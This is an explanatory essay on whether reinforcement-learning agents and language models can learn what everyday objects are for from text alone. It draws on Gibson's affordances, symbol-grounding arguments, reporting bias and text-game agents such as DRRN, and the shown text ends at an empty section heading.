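# Can reinforcement-learning agents learn what everyday objects are for from text alone?

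## Affordances, text games and what counts as learning from text alone

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular agent. For a person, a chair affords sitting, a towel affords drying and a sink affords washing. People learn much of this by handling things from infancy, so adults rarely notice how much they know. A program that only reads and writes text must learn it some other way, if it can learn it at all. Researchers have studied this question largely by training programs to play text games with reinforcement learning. Text games are simulated worlds made of written descriptions and typed commands, and reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training that makes actions leading to reward more likely.

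### What an affordance is

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), he offered it as a substitute for "values", a word with too much philosophical history, and explained it as "what things furnish, for good or ill". A child learns what it can pick up, what hurts, what is edible, what fits inside something else, and what it can use to achieve some further end.

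Thirteen years later, in *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson tied the idea to the animal's body. A level, flat surface affords support if it is large and rigid enough for the animal, so a pond's surface supports a water bug but not a heavy land animal. If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. So what a chair affords depends on its user as well as the chair. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, add that a chair does not afford sitting to an elephant, and that it affords protection from a snarling dog only to someone strong enough to lift it.

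For Gibson, an affordance does not depend on what anyone wants. In a place with a postal service, a postbox affords a letter-writing person the ability to mail a letter, even if that person has none to send today. People can also get affordances wrong, as when someone mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. An affordance is therefore distinct from an agent's knowledge of it, and learning concerns the knowledge.

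Objects usually allow far more uses than people make of them. Gibson's example is a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or part of a wall. Which use is usual depends on custom, and the usual uses are the ones people write about. In *Grounding human-object interaction to affordance behavior in multimodal datasets*, Henlein, Gopinath and colleagues (2023) labelled 600 object-verb pairs, distinguishing what an object's structure allows from its conventional purpose. A person can hold a bottle or a bicycle, but a bottle's conventional purpose is drinking and a bicycle's is riding.

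A novel use is a workable use that writers seldom or never mention. In Glenberg and Robertson's examples, someone who has waded barefoot in a lake can dry their feet with a shirt, and a newspaper can shield a face from the wind, though a matchbook cannot. They also distinguish affordances from norms and goals. A chair on display in a museum still affords sitting, even though people are not supposed to sit on it. A tired person might use the same chair as a seat, while someone changing a light bulb might use it as a step.

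### Reinforcement learning in a world made of words

Barto describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of its environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to try actions and see which ones lead to reward.

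*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents software that generates text games and treats them as partially observable decision processes. The state is the program's complete record of where every object is and what condition it is in, but the agent receives only an observation, the text on the screen. That text can omit much of the state. For example, the game might reply "Taken" whether the agent picks up a key or an apple, and a description may not mention that a chest is locked.

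The program itself stores objects with their properties and a set of rules for changing them. Jansen (2021), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, gives the rule for opening a container:

`open(C) :: $at(P,L) ⊗ $at(C,L) ⊗ closed(C) ⊸ open(C)`

If player P and container C are both at location L, and C is closed, then the action replaces the fact "C is closed" with "C is open". The dollar signs mark facts that survive the change. An affordance in a text game consists only of such facts and rules. A sandwich is edible because someone gave it the property "edible" and wrote a rule for eating. The game's makers therefore build their own common sense into it before any agent plays. In TextWorld, for example, keys open locked doors, and the player can use food in a recipe and then eat it.

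Finding commands that do anything is hard. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Interactive Fiction Games* that, in games written for human players, a 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical commands that the game can process, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Côté and colleagues call the problem of working out which verbs suit which objects "affordance extraction". A player who reads about a tree can guess that climbing or chopping it may work and that eating or driving it will not. Hausknecht and colleagues note that an untrained agent has no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it.

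Experimenters often make the problem easier by giving the agent a valid-action list, the commands that will work at the current step. Jericho, the software of Hausknecht and colleagues, builds the list by saving the game, trying a candidate command, checking whether the world changed, then restoring the save and trying the next. Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas (2021), in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, class the list as a "handicap", an aid that makes a game easier. The list is a very large aid for learning affordances, because it gives the agent much of what it was supposed to learn.

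### A small kitchen game

In an invented one-room game, the agent stands in a kitchen holding a wet plate and can see a towel on a hook, a sink, a closed cupboard and a candle. It is told to put the plate away dry. The program accepts commands to take, open, eat or light one object, to dry one object with another, and to put one object in another. With five objects, that makes 60 possible commands, 20 with a single object and 40 with a pair. The agent earns one point when it puts the dry plate in the cupboard and nothing before that.

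A person needs four commands:

1. *Take towel.* Only four of the 60 commands have any effect at the start: taking the towel, taking the candle, opening the cupboard, and putting the plate in the sink. Anyone who knows that plates are not food and that sinks do not come away in the hand will never consider most of the other 56.
2. *Dry plate with towel.* Four objects could fill the last slot. Knowing that cloth soaks up water rules out the sink, the cupboard and the candle.
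3. *Open cupboard.* The instruction does not mention where plates go. The player has to bring that knowledge along.
4. *Put plate in cupboard.* The point arrives.

An agent that picks at random from the 60 commands will need roughly two hundred tries on average, and more if it drops the plate in the sink first. Choosing at random is workable in a toy kitchen but hopeless with 240 billion commands.

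A common way to learn from a delayed reward is to keep an estimate, written Q(o, a), of the future reward that follows from command a after observation o. When a command brings reward r and a new observation o′, the method moves the estimate towards r + γ · max Q(o′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next command a′. With γ at 0.9, the first success moves the estimate for *put plate in cupboard* towards 1. On later plays, *open cupboard* moves towards 0.9, *dry plate with towel* towards 0.81 and *take towel* towards 0.73. In most text games, value has to spread back through more commands than this, since Côté and colleagues put the usual rate at about one reward every 10 to 20 steps even for perfect play.

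None of these numbers involves water or cloth. If every word in the game were replaced with a made-up one, an agent that began with no knowledge of language would reach the same estimates after the same amount of trial and error, while a person would lose the whole head start that comes from knowing the words.

With the valid-action list, the agent chooses among four commands at the start instead of 60, and *dry plate with candle* never appears. It still has to discover that the towel helps it make progress and the candle does not, but it no longer has to discover what dries a plate. If there were no towel and the player wore a cotton shirt, a person would dry the plate with the shirt. In the game, that command fails unless the author wrote a rule for it, so a game of this kind can reward only novel uses that its author foresaw.

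### Where the knowledge could come from

An agent trained only by reward can learn which commands succeed in a text game and which earn rewards, but everything it learns this way is a fact about that game's rules. Because the game's author bases some of those rules on the real world, the agent also picks up some human knowledge second-hand, through trial and error.

Human writing is a far richer source, and an agent can learn from it before it plays. Pretraining means training a language model to predict words across a very large body of text. A model predicting the next word after "she dried her hands on the" will do better if it favours "towel" over "candle", and millions of such predictions leave it with a detailed record of which words appear near each other, called distributional information. HAL, a much older and simpler program that Glenberg and Robertson describe, collected this kind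 of information by counting. It slid a ten-word window over about 300 million words and scored each pair of words by how close together they were, with 10 points for neighbours, 9 for words with one word between them, and so on. "Street" and "road" came out as similar because similar words surround them, even though they rarely appear in the same sentence.

Agents can also get written knowledge by other routes. In *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) let their agents consult ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as that an apple belongs in the refrigerator. Whichever route the text takes, its writers leave out what their readers already know. Henlein and colleagues point out that a caption such as "person driving a car" usually contains nothing about the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

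People get those unwritten parts from bodily experience. Henlein and colleagues note that humans mostly learn what things are for by using them or watching others use them. In Gibson's 1966 account, a child first gathers information by looking, listening and touching, and talk then consolidates what the child has learned. Whether words can teach this without such experience is the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how words come to be about things.

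Jansen's survey calls text worlds "embodied" environments because the player's character moves between places and acts on things. The term can mislead, since the character's body is only described in words. In the stricter sense, embodiment means having a body that can sense and act physically, in the real world or in a physical simulation.

"Learning from text alone" can describe an agent that starts with no knowledge of language and learns everything from the reward in its games, or a pretrained language model that may then also be trained with reward. When a pretrained model plays well, it may have learned very little from the reward. To find out how much, an experimenter has to compare it with the same model before reward training, or with an agent that was never pretrained.

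### Five tests of having learned an affordance

Suppose a researcher reports that an agent has learned what a towel is for. The report could mean at least five things.

The weakest claim is that the agent can name an object's usual use. Asked what a towel is for, it answers "drying". This test is easy to run and easy to pass by recall. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AFFORDANCE20Q* that a model that knows an object is a knife can answer "cutting" from a stored pairing of the two words, without considering the sharp, rigid edge that makes cutting possible.

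In a familiar-object test, the agent must dry the plate in a game using a kind of object it met in training. Success shows that it can use the object at the right moment to reach a goal, which takes more than knowing a definition. But the agent may only have memorised a high-value command, like the one worth 0.81 in the kitchen.

An unseen-object test replaces the towel with something that never appeared in the training games, say a dishcloth. Murugesan and colleagues built this into their tidying game by training agents on two thirds of the objects and keeping the rest for a separate set of test games. The test measures different things in different agents, though. An agent that began with no language doesn't know what "dishcloth" means, and can only go by the surrounding description or try commands. A pretrained model has almost certainly read about dishcloths many times, even though the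 games left them out, so its success may reflect what it read rather than anything it generalised from reward.

In the novel-use test, the agent must work out from physical properties a use that nobody taught it, such as drying feet with a shirt, or blocking the wind with a newspaper rather than a matchbook. But it is hard to check everything a large model has read, and somebody may well have written about drying their feet on a shirt. Jiang and colleagues get around this by hiding what the object is. Their model sees eight candidate affordances and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the hidden object's material, shape, size and surface before it must pick the right one. They excluded affordances that depend on hidden machinery, such as a microwave's heating, because no question about shape or material would reveal them. The design prevents the model from simply recalling a use from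 the object's name, such as cutting from "knife". It doesn't quite test novelty, because the correct answer may be an ordinary use of the hidden object.

The last test is the body test, in which the agent has to carry out the action. Drying a real plate requires gripping both the plate and the cloth, and wiping with enough pressure without dropping either. A text game reduces all of this to one command. Côté and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets researchers study planning without dealing with physical actions such as turning doorknobs, but it gives a text-only agent no practice at those actions.

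An agent need not pass the five tests in a fixed order. Henlein and colleagues cite work in robotics in which a machine uses an object successfully without knowing its name, so an agent can pass the body test and fail the naming test. Text-only agents are likely to do better on the naming test than on the body test. Gibson thought that a child first learns what things afford her, relative to her own legs and hands, and only later what they afford other people. A program that has only read about towels has no hands to measure them against, but it can learn what towels afford the people who wrote about them.

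## Arguments that words alone can or cannot teach what objects are for

Philosophers, psychologists and linguists disagree about whether a program can learn what objects are for by reading. Much of their disagreement is about whether a program that writes "towel" is referring to towels at all. But an agent could mean nothing by its words and still reach for the right object. So each argument also needs testing against a practical case, such as what an agent that has read a great deal should be expected to do with a wet plate if the argument is sound.

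### Symbols explained by more symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language with nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown mark with other unknown marks, so the learner can go round for ever without finding out what any of them is about. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would leave the task just as impossible. That is close to a language model's situation. His reasoning runs:

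1. A program that handles only symbols can explain a symbol only through other symbols.
2. A symbol has meaning of its own only if something besides symbols ties it to the world.
3. So the program's symbols have no meaning of their own, and whatever meaning they carry comes from the people who read them.

Harnad's solution starts with the senses, but it leaves a large role for language. Someone who has learned by sight to recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra the first time they see one if they have read that it is a horse with stripes. By the same reasoning, a person who has handled cloth and water can learn from one sentence what a chamois leather is for. The argument is therefore a problem only for a learner with no such experience.

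Harnad was writing about programs that rearrange symbols by explicit rules. He expected neural networks to learn the missing connection between names and sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only one has no sensory input to connect names with. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such a model faces the same difficulty in a new form. It computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that, like dictionary entries, come from text.

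Harnad gives a better reply in another footnote, which limits the problem to theories of the mind. If symbols alone produce the performance that engineers want, he writes, nobody has a reason to demand meaning as well. The argument therefore doesn't imply that an agent will get towels wrong. Harnad did expect trouble in practice, though. Programs of his day could describe a scene sensibly but not "know" that a phone stays in the room after the caller hangs up and leaves. He thought such surprises would probably never end, because no programmer can anticipate every situation, and he expected grounding to help most in robotics and machine vision. On this view, an agent trained on text should describe towels well, make occasional mistakes in situations that nobody foresaw, and struggle to handle a real towel.

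### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned a similar worry into a prediction about behaviour. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways in the other's place.

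Bender and Koller expect the octopus to handle small talk, since it has seen plenty of it, but to fail when a castaway asks for help with a coconut catapult, or grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to fend off a bear. They take meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has seen only the words, and they argue that nobody can work out the intentions from words alone. They conclude that it cannot learn what the messages mean, and that its answers will eventually reveal this.

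Both hard cases are affordance problems. Someone building a catapult has to know that a coconut is heavy and compact enough to throw, and that the arm must bend or pivot without snapping. Someone facing a bear has to know what a person can do with a stick. None of this follows from the fact that "coconut" often appears near "tree".

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer the catapult question plausibly, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. They therefore drop the prediction of failure from their own version of the story and keep only the question of meaning. Their reply weakens Bender and Koller's prediction, but a plan that looks plausible to a reader may still fail to throw a coconut. Also, the octopus overheard two people, whereas a language model has read much of the internet, including catapult instructions, so a good answer may show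 only that catapults are less novel in writing than the story requires.

### What people leave out

Even if words can in principle carry knowledge of objects, text may lack that knowledge because writers leave it out. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme showed that how often something appears in text can differ greatly from how common it is in life. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Writers said people "were late" about 15 times as often as they said people "were on time". When a program extracted general facts from text, eyes came up as something people have almost a million times, and spleens fewer than 1,600 times.

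The paper attributes this reporting bias to conversational manners. Speakers avoid telling people what they already know and prefer what is interesting, so nobody mentions that a man has two legs. Some knowledge rarely reaches text because people have it from birth or learn it by moving around in the world before they can talk. One of the paper's examples, that you can't grab something out of reach, is a fact about affordances. The argument against learning from text is that a text-only learner can learn only what text records, and text omits much of what everyone knows about handling things, so the learner will miss that knowledge or get a distorted picture of it.

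Gordon and Van Durme themselves offer a partial reply, which is that writers presuppose things they would never state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Similarly, "there was no towel, so she used her shirt" conveys the usual use of a towel and a novel use of a shirt. A learner that only counts phrases will miss most of this information, but one that models whole sentences may pick it up.

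Work on colour provides a test, because writers often leave out a colour that readers would assume. *Green banana*, for example, is more common in books than *yellow banana*. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected human judgements of the colours of 521 objects to test the hypothesis that language models inherit this bias from their training text. The models of the time did no better than phrase counts. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same objects. For things with a single typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour that most often precedes the word in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The small models scored between 34% and 43%. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% after seeing five worked examples, and the largest version of Google's PaLM reached 81%. Across all the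 objects, larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.66, up from 0.53) and slightly less with the phrase counts.

So scale alone overcame one kind of reporting bias. Liu and colleagues warn that longer passages may state the typical colours that short phrases leave out, in which case the large models may simply have memorised more. Colour is also easy to describe, since one word is enough. Explaining how hard to grip a wet plate takes many more words, and people rarely have reason to do it.

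The dispute has continued in work on vision-language models, which learn from captioned images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies whether there are kinds of information that everyone omits from captions unless instructed to include them. If so, a larger collection of ordinary captions would still lack that information. The paper also notes that researchers dealt with a similar, earlier problem in text by building large collections of commonsense facts and training models on them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends training on text that spells out object attributes, spatial relations and physical laws. Yet it attributes errors about the physical world to a lack of physical grounding and calls them fundamental. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because if extra text fixes a failure, the model lacked information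 that text could supply, and a body was not the only possible source of it.

Some failures that look like missing knowledge have another cause. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models everyday problems in which eye-catching details, such as numbers, draw attention away from an unstated physical requirement. In the title's example, a person who wants a clean car has to bring the car, however short the distance. All the models were vulnerable to some degree, and they did worse as the number of distracting figures rose. Sometimes a model recognised the trap and still answered wrongly. But models that had accepted the original framing could often supply the relevant common sense once that framing was removed. Reporting bias can't explain failures in which a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

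Reporting bias would do little to hide the usual uses of household objects, because when a story mentions a towel, someone is generally drying something with it. Text is more likely to omit the conditions that make the use work, such as the towel not already being soaked, and what the action feels like.

### A body to measure things against

Gibson defines an affordance in relation to a particular agent's body, which suggests a more direct objection. A text-only program has no body, so it cannot use objects for sitting or drying, and it has no affordances of its own to learn.

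It is true that a towel affords nothing to a program without a body, but the knowledge at issue is what a towel affords people, and a third party can know that. A person can know that a chair does not afford sitting to an elephant. A reader without hands can learn from text how wide a box an adult can grasp in one hand, and use that fact to choose a box for someone else to carry. Anyone who still objects that the program needs a body has to show that this kind of knowledge depends on having one at some deeper level.

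Research on how people read is one source of support for the view that words alone cannot teach what objects are for. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper by 12 researchers including Glenberg, reviews evidence that words such as "pick", "lick" and "kick" raise activity in the brain areas that move the hand, mouth and foot. Some researchers think people cannot understand concepts without this activity, others that it helps, and others that it is a by-product. The consensus paper takes the view that it plays some part in understanding. However, evidence about how people understand words does not show that there is no other way to understand them.

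Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, ask what a model would need in order to use words as people do. They take a word's meaning to be a pointer into a person's store of concepts, which perception and action connect to the world. On hearing "watch out for the car", a person knows what to look for, why it is dangerous, and that the pavement is safer than the road. Lake and Murphy draw up five abilities that such a concept should support:

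- describing what is in view, and understanding such descriptions, as in "the orangutan is using a makeshift umbrella"
- choosing words to suit one's own goals, as in "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter"
- responding properly to instructions, such as "pick up the knife carefully"
- understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- changing one's beliefs on being told something, such as that umbrellas fail in winds over 18 knots

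Several of these examples are about affordances. The orangutan's umbrella is a novel use, and the warning about wind concerns cases where an object's usual use fails. Lake and Murphy granted that the language models of 2020 captured which words people find similar, but thought the models depended too much on patterns in text and too little on the desires, goals and beliefs that people express in words.

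Language models now follow instructions and combine ideas far better than they did when Lake and Murphy wrote. In a later post about their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models have become more capable since 2023, but also more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools. The last two changes supply some of what Lake and Murphy said was missing. If a model trained on millions of pictures recognises a makeshift umbrella, its success doesn't support the claim that words are enough.

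In *Conceptual blending in humans and language models*, Lynn (2026) makes a version of the bodily argument that concentrates on goals. Lynn asks why people who combine two ideas pick out some features and ignore others. Someone who sees a tiltrotor aircraft for the first time and wants to know how it flies takes the upward-facing propellers from the idea of a helicopter and the wings from the idea of an aeroplane, and ignores the number of windows. The goal determines which affordances matter, and in Lynn's account human goals ultimately come from the body's need to keep itself alive. Language models have what Lynn calls proxy-goals, which come from training and from the wording of the request.

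Drying one's feet with a shirt fits this pattern, because cold, wet feet make a shirt's absorbency relevant and its colour irrelevant. Lynn accepts that language models produce real novelty and may have structured internal representations, so the account does not rule out their finding such uses. If the account is right, models should find them more readily when the request names the goal than when they have to notice the need themselves. Lynn's evidence is a conceptual analysis and a toy program that illustrates the human side, so the difference between people and models remains a hypothesis.

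Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further, arguing that people taking in a scene identify objects and opportunities for action, while a language model at the corresponding stage only splits text into pieces. They hold that these models learn how language behaves but form no representations of the world, and that scale makes the output more fluent without changing this. There is evidence against their claim that the models contain no such representations.

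### What patterns of words preserve

The case for learning from text starts from the distributional hypothesis, which the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s. It holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. Körner and colleagues give the example of "whale" and "dolphin", which both appear near "sea", "fish" and "ocean". For objects, the argument also assumes that what people do with things shapes how they write about them. Wet hands, dishes and hooks turn up around "towel" because of where people keep towels and how they use them. A learner that captures these contexts should therefore capture some of what people do with objects.

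Psychologists including Max Louwerse and Gary Lupyan have argued that language already records bodily experience. Körner and colleagues describe reading as a kind of second-hand experience and hold that some of the knowledge people gain through their bodies can be recovered from large collections of text. But to explain how language can ground a word, they use Harnad's example of a reader who learns what a zebra is by already knowing horses. The example shows that words can extend experience but leaves open whether they can replace it from the start.

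Coelho Mollo and Millière collect experiments on models trained only on text. In one, researchers drew small grids in text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples pairing grid positions with words such as "left". GPT-3 could then apply related direction words missing from the examples, even after the researchers rotated the grid. In another, GPT-3 was given a few colour names with their numerical codes and produced good codes for other names. A third study compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a simple linear mapping could convert one group's internal representations into the other's. The match was better for larger models. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that text-trained models contain nothing that resembles the world.

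The direction and colour experiments began with a few examples that tied words to something else, so GPT-3 needed help to connect its internal layout to the grid. Space and colour are also unusually orderly. "Left" and "right" largely define each other, while what a shirt can do depends on its weave, thickness, size and whether somebody is wearing it. Similarity between words is also a poor guide to use. The words "shirt" and "jacket" appear in similar contexts, but a waterproof jacket, unlike a shirt, is useless for drying feet. Glenberg and Robertson designed an experiment around this weakness in older models that only measured similarity.

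A defender of the distributional view can reply that a model which predicts whole sentences learns more than similarity between words. If it has learned that cotton soaks up water and that many shirts are cotton, it can infer that a shirt could dry feet without having read about anyone doing so. Whether models actually do this has to be tested. The distributional view gives reason to expect them to work out novel uses when writers mention the relevant properties somewhere, but much less reason to expect them to learn movements, which writers describe only roughly.

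### Referring to towels without touching one

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend text-trained models on a different point. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding": links from words to the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, and to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's question, because the others connect one representation to another. They therefore argue that Harnad's own solution fails, since it ties words to sensory representations without explaining how those representations come to be about anything.

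They illustrate the gap with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. Engineers train a model on the lifelong recordings of millions of people until it can convincingly continue any stretch of recording. The model has all the sensory links one could ask for, but it has had no more direct contact with the world than a language model has, because it has only learned from a richer record.

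On some theories of reference, an internal state refers to something when it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing in a way that the system uses, and it must have a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information, so that it can be wrong. Text-trained models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had dealt with the world. Similarly, most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but they can still refer to it.

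For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training rewards the language model for answers that score well. Rewarding true answers gives the model a task that depends on how the world is, whereas predicting the next word concerns only text.

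The human judge is the weakest part of this account, at least for objects. A rater who marks down "dry the plate with a candle" brings knowledge of the world into the training. But the rater reads the answer without trying it, so an error that looks right can earn the reward. Philosophers also still dispute the general claim. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here but considers the problem unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes reference from the relations among a model's internal representations, and holds that fluency alone does not settle whether a model refers to anything.

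Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are entirely right that a model's words can refer to things, little would follow about affordances, and they explicitly make no claim that the models understand language. In their example, people can refer to uranium without any idea how to handle it. Similarly, a model's word "towel" could refer to towels while the model held false beliefs about what towels do.

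### Consequences inside a text game

In a text game, unlike in reading, the agent's words have effects. In SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, a person could type an instruction to pick up a big red block, and the program would move a virtual block. A text-game agent takes the person's role. It types *dry plate with towel*, the plate's record changes from wet to dry, and the agent may receive a reward. If words are grounded by being used in actions that the world can correct, then the agent's words are grounded.

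This reasoning has some force when judged by the two conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set out. Some state inside the trained agent may track whether the plate is wet, the agent uses that state to choose its next command, and reward has shaped the state for that job. But it is unclear whether the state is about real plates, because it is directly connected to an entry in the game's records, and to real plates only because the game's author had them in mind. If the author changed the rule so that candles dry plates, the same training would teach the agent that they do.

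So playing a text game can correct a mistaken idea that an agent learned from reading, but only where the game's rules are more accurate. The rules are often accurate for an object's usual uses, since authors write those rules first. Playing cannot correct mistakes about uses the author did not foresee or movements that typed commands leave out.

### Where the arguments expect different results

None of the arguments against learning from text alone gives much reason to expect a model to fail on objects' usual uses. Harnad argues that a dictionary means nothing to a reader who has only the dictionary, but its entry for "towel" is still correct. Bender and Koller's octopus can reply plausibly as long as the conversation stays familiar. People tend to leave obvious facts out of what they write (reporting bias), but they do mention drying when they write about towels. A model's answer that towels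 are for drying is therefore not evidence for either side, however large the model or the test.

The arguments lead to different predictions about novel uses of objects. Bender and Koller expected a system trained on words alone to fail when somebody needs an unfamiliar object to do a job. On the distributional view, the system should succeed wherever text records the properties that make the use possible. If reporting bias is the obstacle, success should depend on how often people write about the property. Many writers mention that cotton soaks up water, but few mention that a shirt is too small to dry a car in one go. On Lynn's account, the model may also need somebody to state the goal. The car-wash results are a reason to test novel uses inside a task as well as by direct question, since a model may know the relevant fact and still not act on it.

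The two sides also disagree about physical execution, although the defenders claim less than they may appear to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things without a body, which does not imply that it could handle them. They also treat the difference between text and full sensory recordings as one of degree, with text carrying some information about how human action affects the world, but much less. A follower of Harnad or Gibson has more reason to think that skill with objects must come from sensing and moving. Consider a robot that learns to dry dishes after its controller has been trained on internet text. If text carries some of what people learn by handling objects, the robot should need less practice at gripping and wiping. Otherwise, it may choose the towel at once but still need as much practice as a robot without that training.

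## Agents trained only by reward inside text games

The simplest way to test whether a text game can teach what objects are for is to train an agent that starts with no knowledge of language. Researchers built many such agents between about 2015 and 2022, using small neural networks whose settings began as random numbers. Agents built on language models have since overtaken them, but the earlier agents remain useful evidence because whatever they learned about apples or lanterns must have come from the games.

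### Learning that hunger leads to the kitchen

Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one of the earliest of these agents and a small house, Home World, for it to explore. The house has a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen and a garden, each with one thing to use, such as an apple in the kitchen. Each game starts in a random room with a quest such as "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now". The correct response is to go to the kitchen and type *eat apple*. The wording is deliberately awkward, so that an agent that reacts only to the word "sleepy" will go to the wrong room.

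The agent consists of two networks. One reads the text word by word and condenses it into a vector. The other uses that vector to score every verb and every object, and the value of a command is the average of its verb and object scores. Finishing the quest earns a reward and every step deducts 0.01 points, so the agent loses a little by typing *eat apple* in the bedroom, where there is no apple. Reward trains both networks together.

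After about 50 rounds of 50 training games each, the agent completed every quest, while an agent choosing at random completed about 10%. Simpler agents that ignored word order, or looked only at pairs of neighbouring words, completed 46% and 48%, because they confused quests where the player is hungry and not sleepy with quests where the player is sleepy and not hungry. The successful agent had no list of valid actions, so it learned for itself which verbs go with which objects, though it had only 40 commands to choose from and a vocabulary of 84 words.

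Every word started with a random vector. By the end of training, "pizza" and "kitchen" had moved close to "hungry", and the words for the other rooms had formed their own clusters. In a second house with the same rooms arranged differently, an agent that kept its trained reading network mastered the new layout about 20 rounds sooner than one that started from scratch.

An agent that links pizza with hunger has not necessarily learned what pizza is for, because the same process can produce associations that make no sense outside the game. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards from the adventure game Zork I to fine-tune a pretrained language model. The vector for "bloody axe" moved towards "kitchen", because the two appear together early in the game in a situation that earns reward. "Egg"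 and "nest" moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. Training on reward brings together words that occur on the way to the same points, whether they are related outside the game, like pizza and hunger, or mostly unrelated, like axes and kitchens.

### Scoring the commands on offer

The agent in Home World scores a fixed set of verbs and objects, which stops working when commands are long or change from moment to moment. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, dealt with this by having the agent score only the commands that the game offers at the current step. They called their design the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, or DRRN. One network turns the text describing the situation, s, into a vector h(s), and another turns the text of each available command, a, into a vector h(a). The value of a command is the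 inner product of the two:

Q(s, a) = h(s) · h(a)

The agent picks each command with probability proportional to exp(α·Q(s, a)), where α is a constant, so it chooses high-value commands more often but still tries others. It learns by the rule from the kitchen game, moving Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the commands available there. Here, though, training adjusts two networks instead of the entries in a table of estimates. Learning about *take lamp* would change only one entry in a table, but in a network it also changes the value of other commands that share words with it, such as *take sword*.

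Ji He and colleagues tested the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN) on two games that offer the player a handful of choices at each step. In Saving John, it averaged 18.7 points, and the best of the other designs averaged 9.0. In Machine of Death, it averaged 11.2, and the best of the others averaged 5.2. People who had practised Machine of Death averaged 16.0, and people new to it averaged −5.5.

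To check whether the agent understood its choices, two people then reworded almost every command in Machine of Death. The agent, which had trained only on the originals, still averaged 10.5. He and colleagues took this as evidence that it was extracting meaning rather than memorising strings. That reading is generous, because more than four fifths of the words in the new versions were already in the game's vocabulary. The agent also treats a command as an unordered collection of words, so a rewording that keeps a few telltale words will keep much of the command's estimated value. The values from one rival network, which played the game far worse, changed slightly less under rewording than the DRRN's did.

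### What the valid-action list gives away

Saving John has its choices written into the game. Most of the older adventure games that researchers use do not, so the DRRN depends on Jericho's valid-action list to play them. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, point out that this list leaks information. If *unlock box* is on it, there is a locked box nearby, whatever the description mentions. Some entries, such as picking up gold, look like good ideas in almost any situation. The list also gives away almost everything about affordances. In the kitchen game, for example, it never included *dry plate with candle*.

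An agent can play without the list of valid commands. Osborne and colleagues describe designs in which a separate network learns from the agent's failures which commands change nothing, so that the agent can stop considering them. Such a network has to learn affordances as the game defines them. But the agents in the best-known experiment on whether text games require any understanding of words were given the list.

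### Replacing every text with a number

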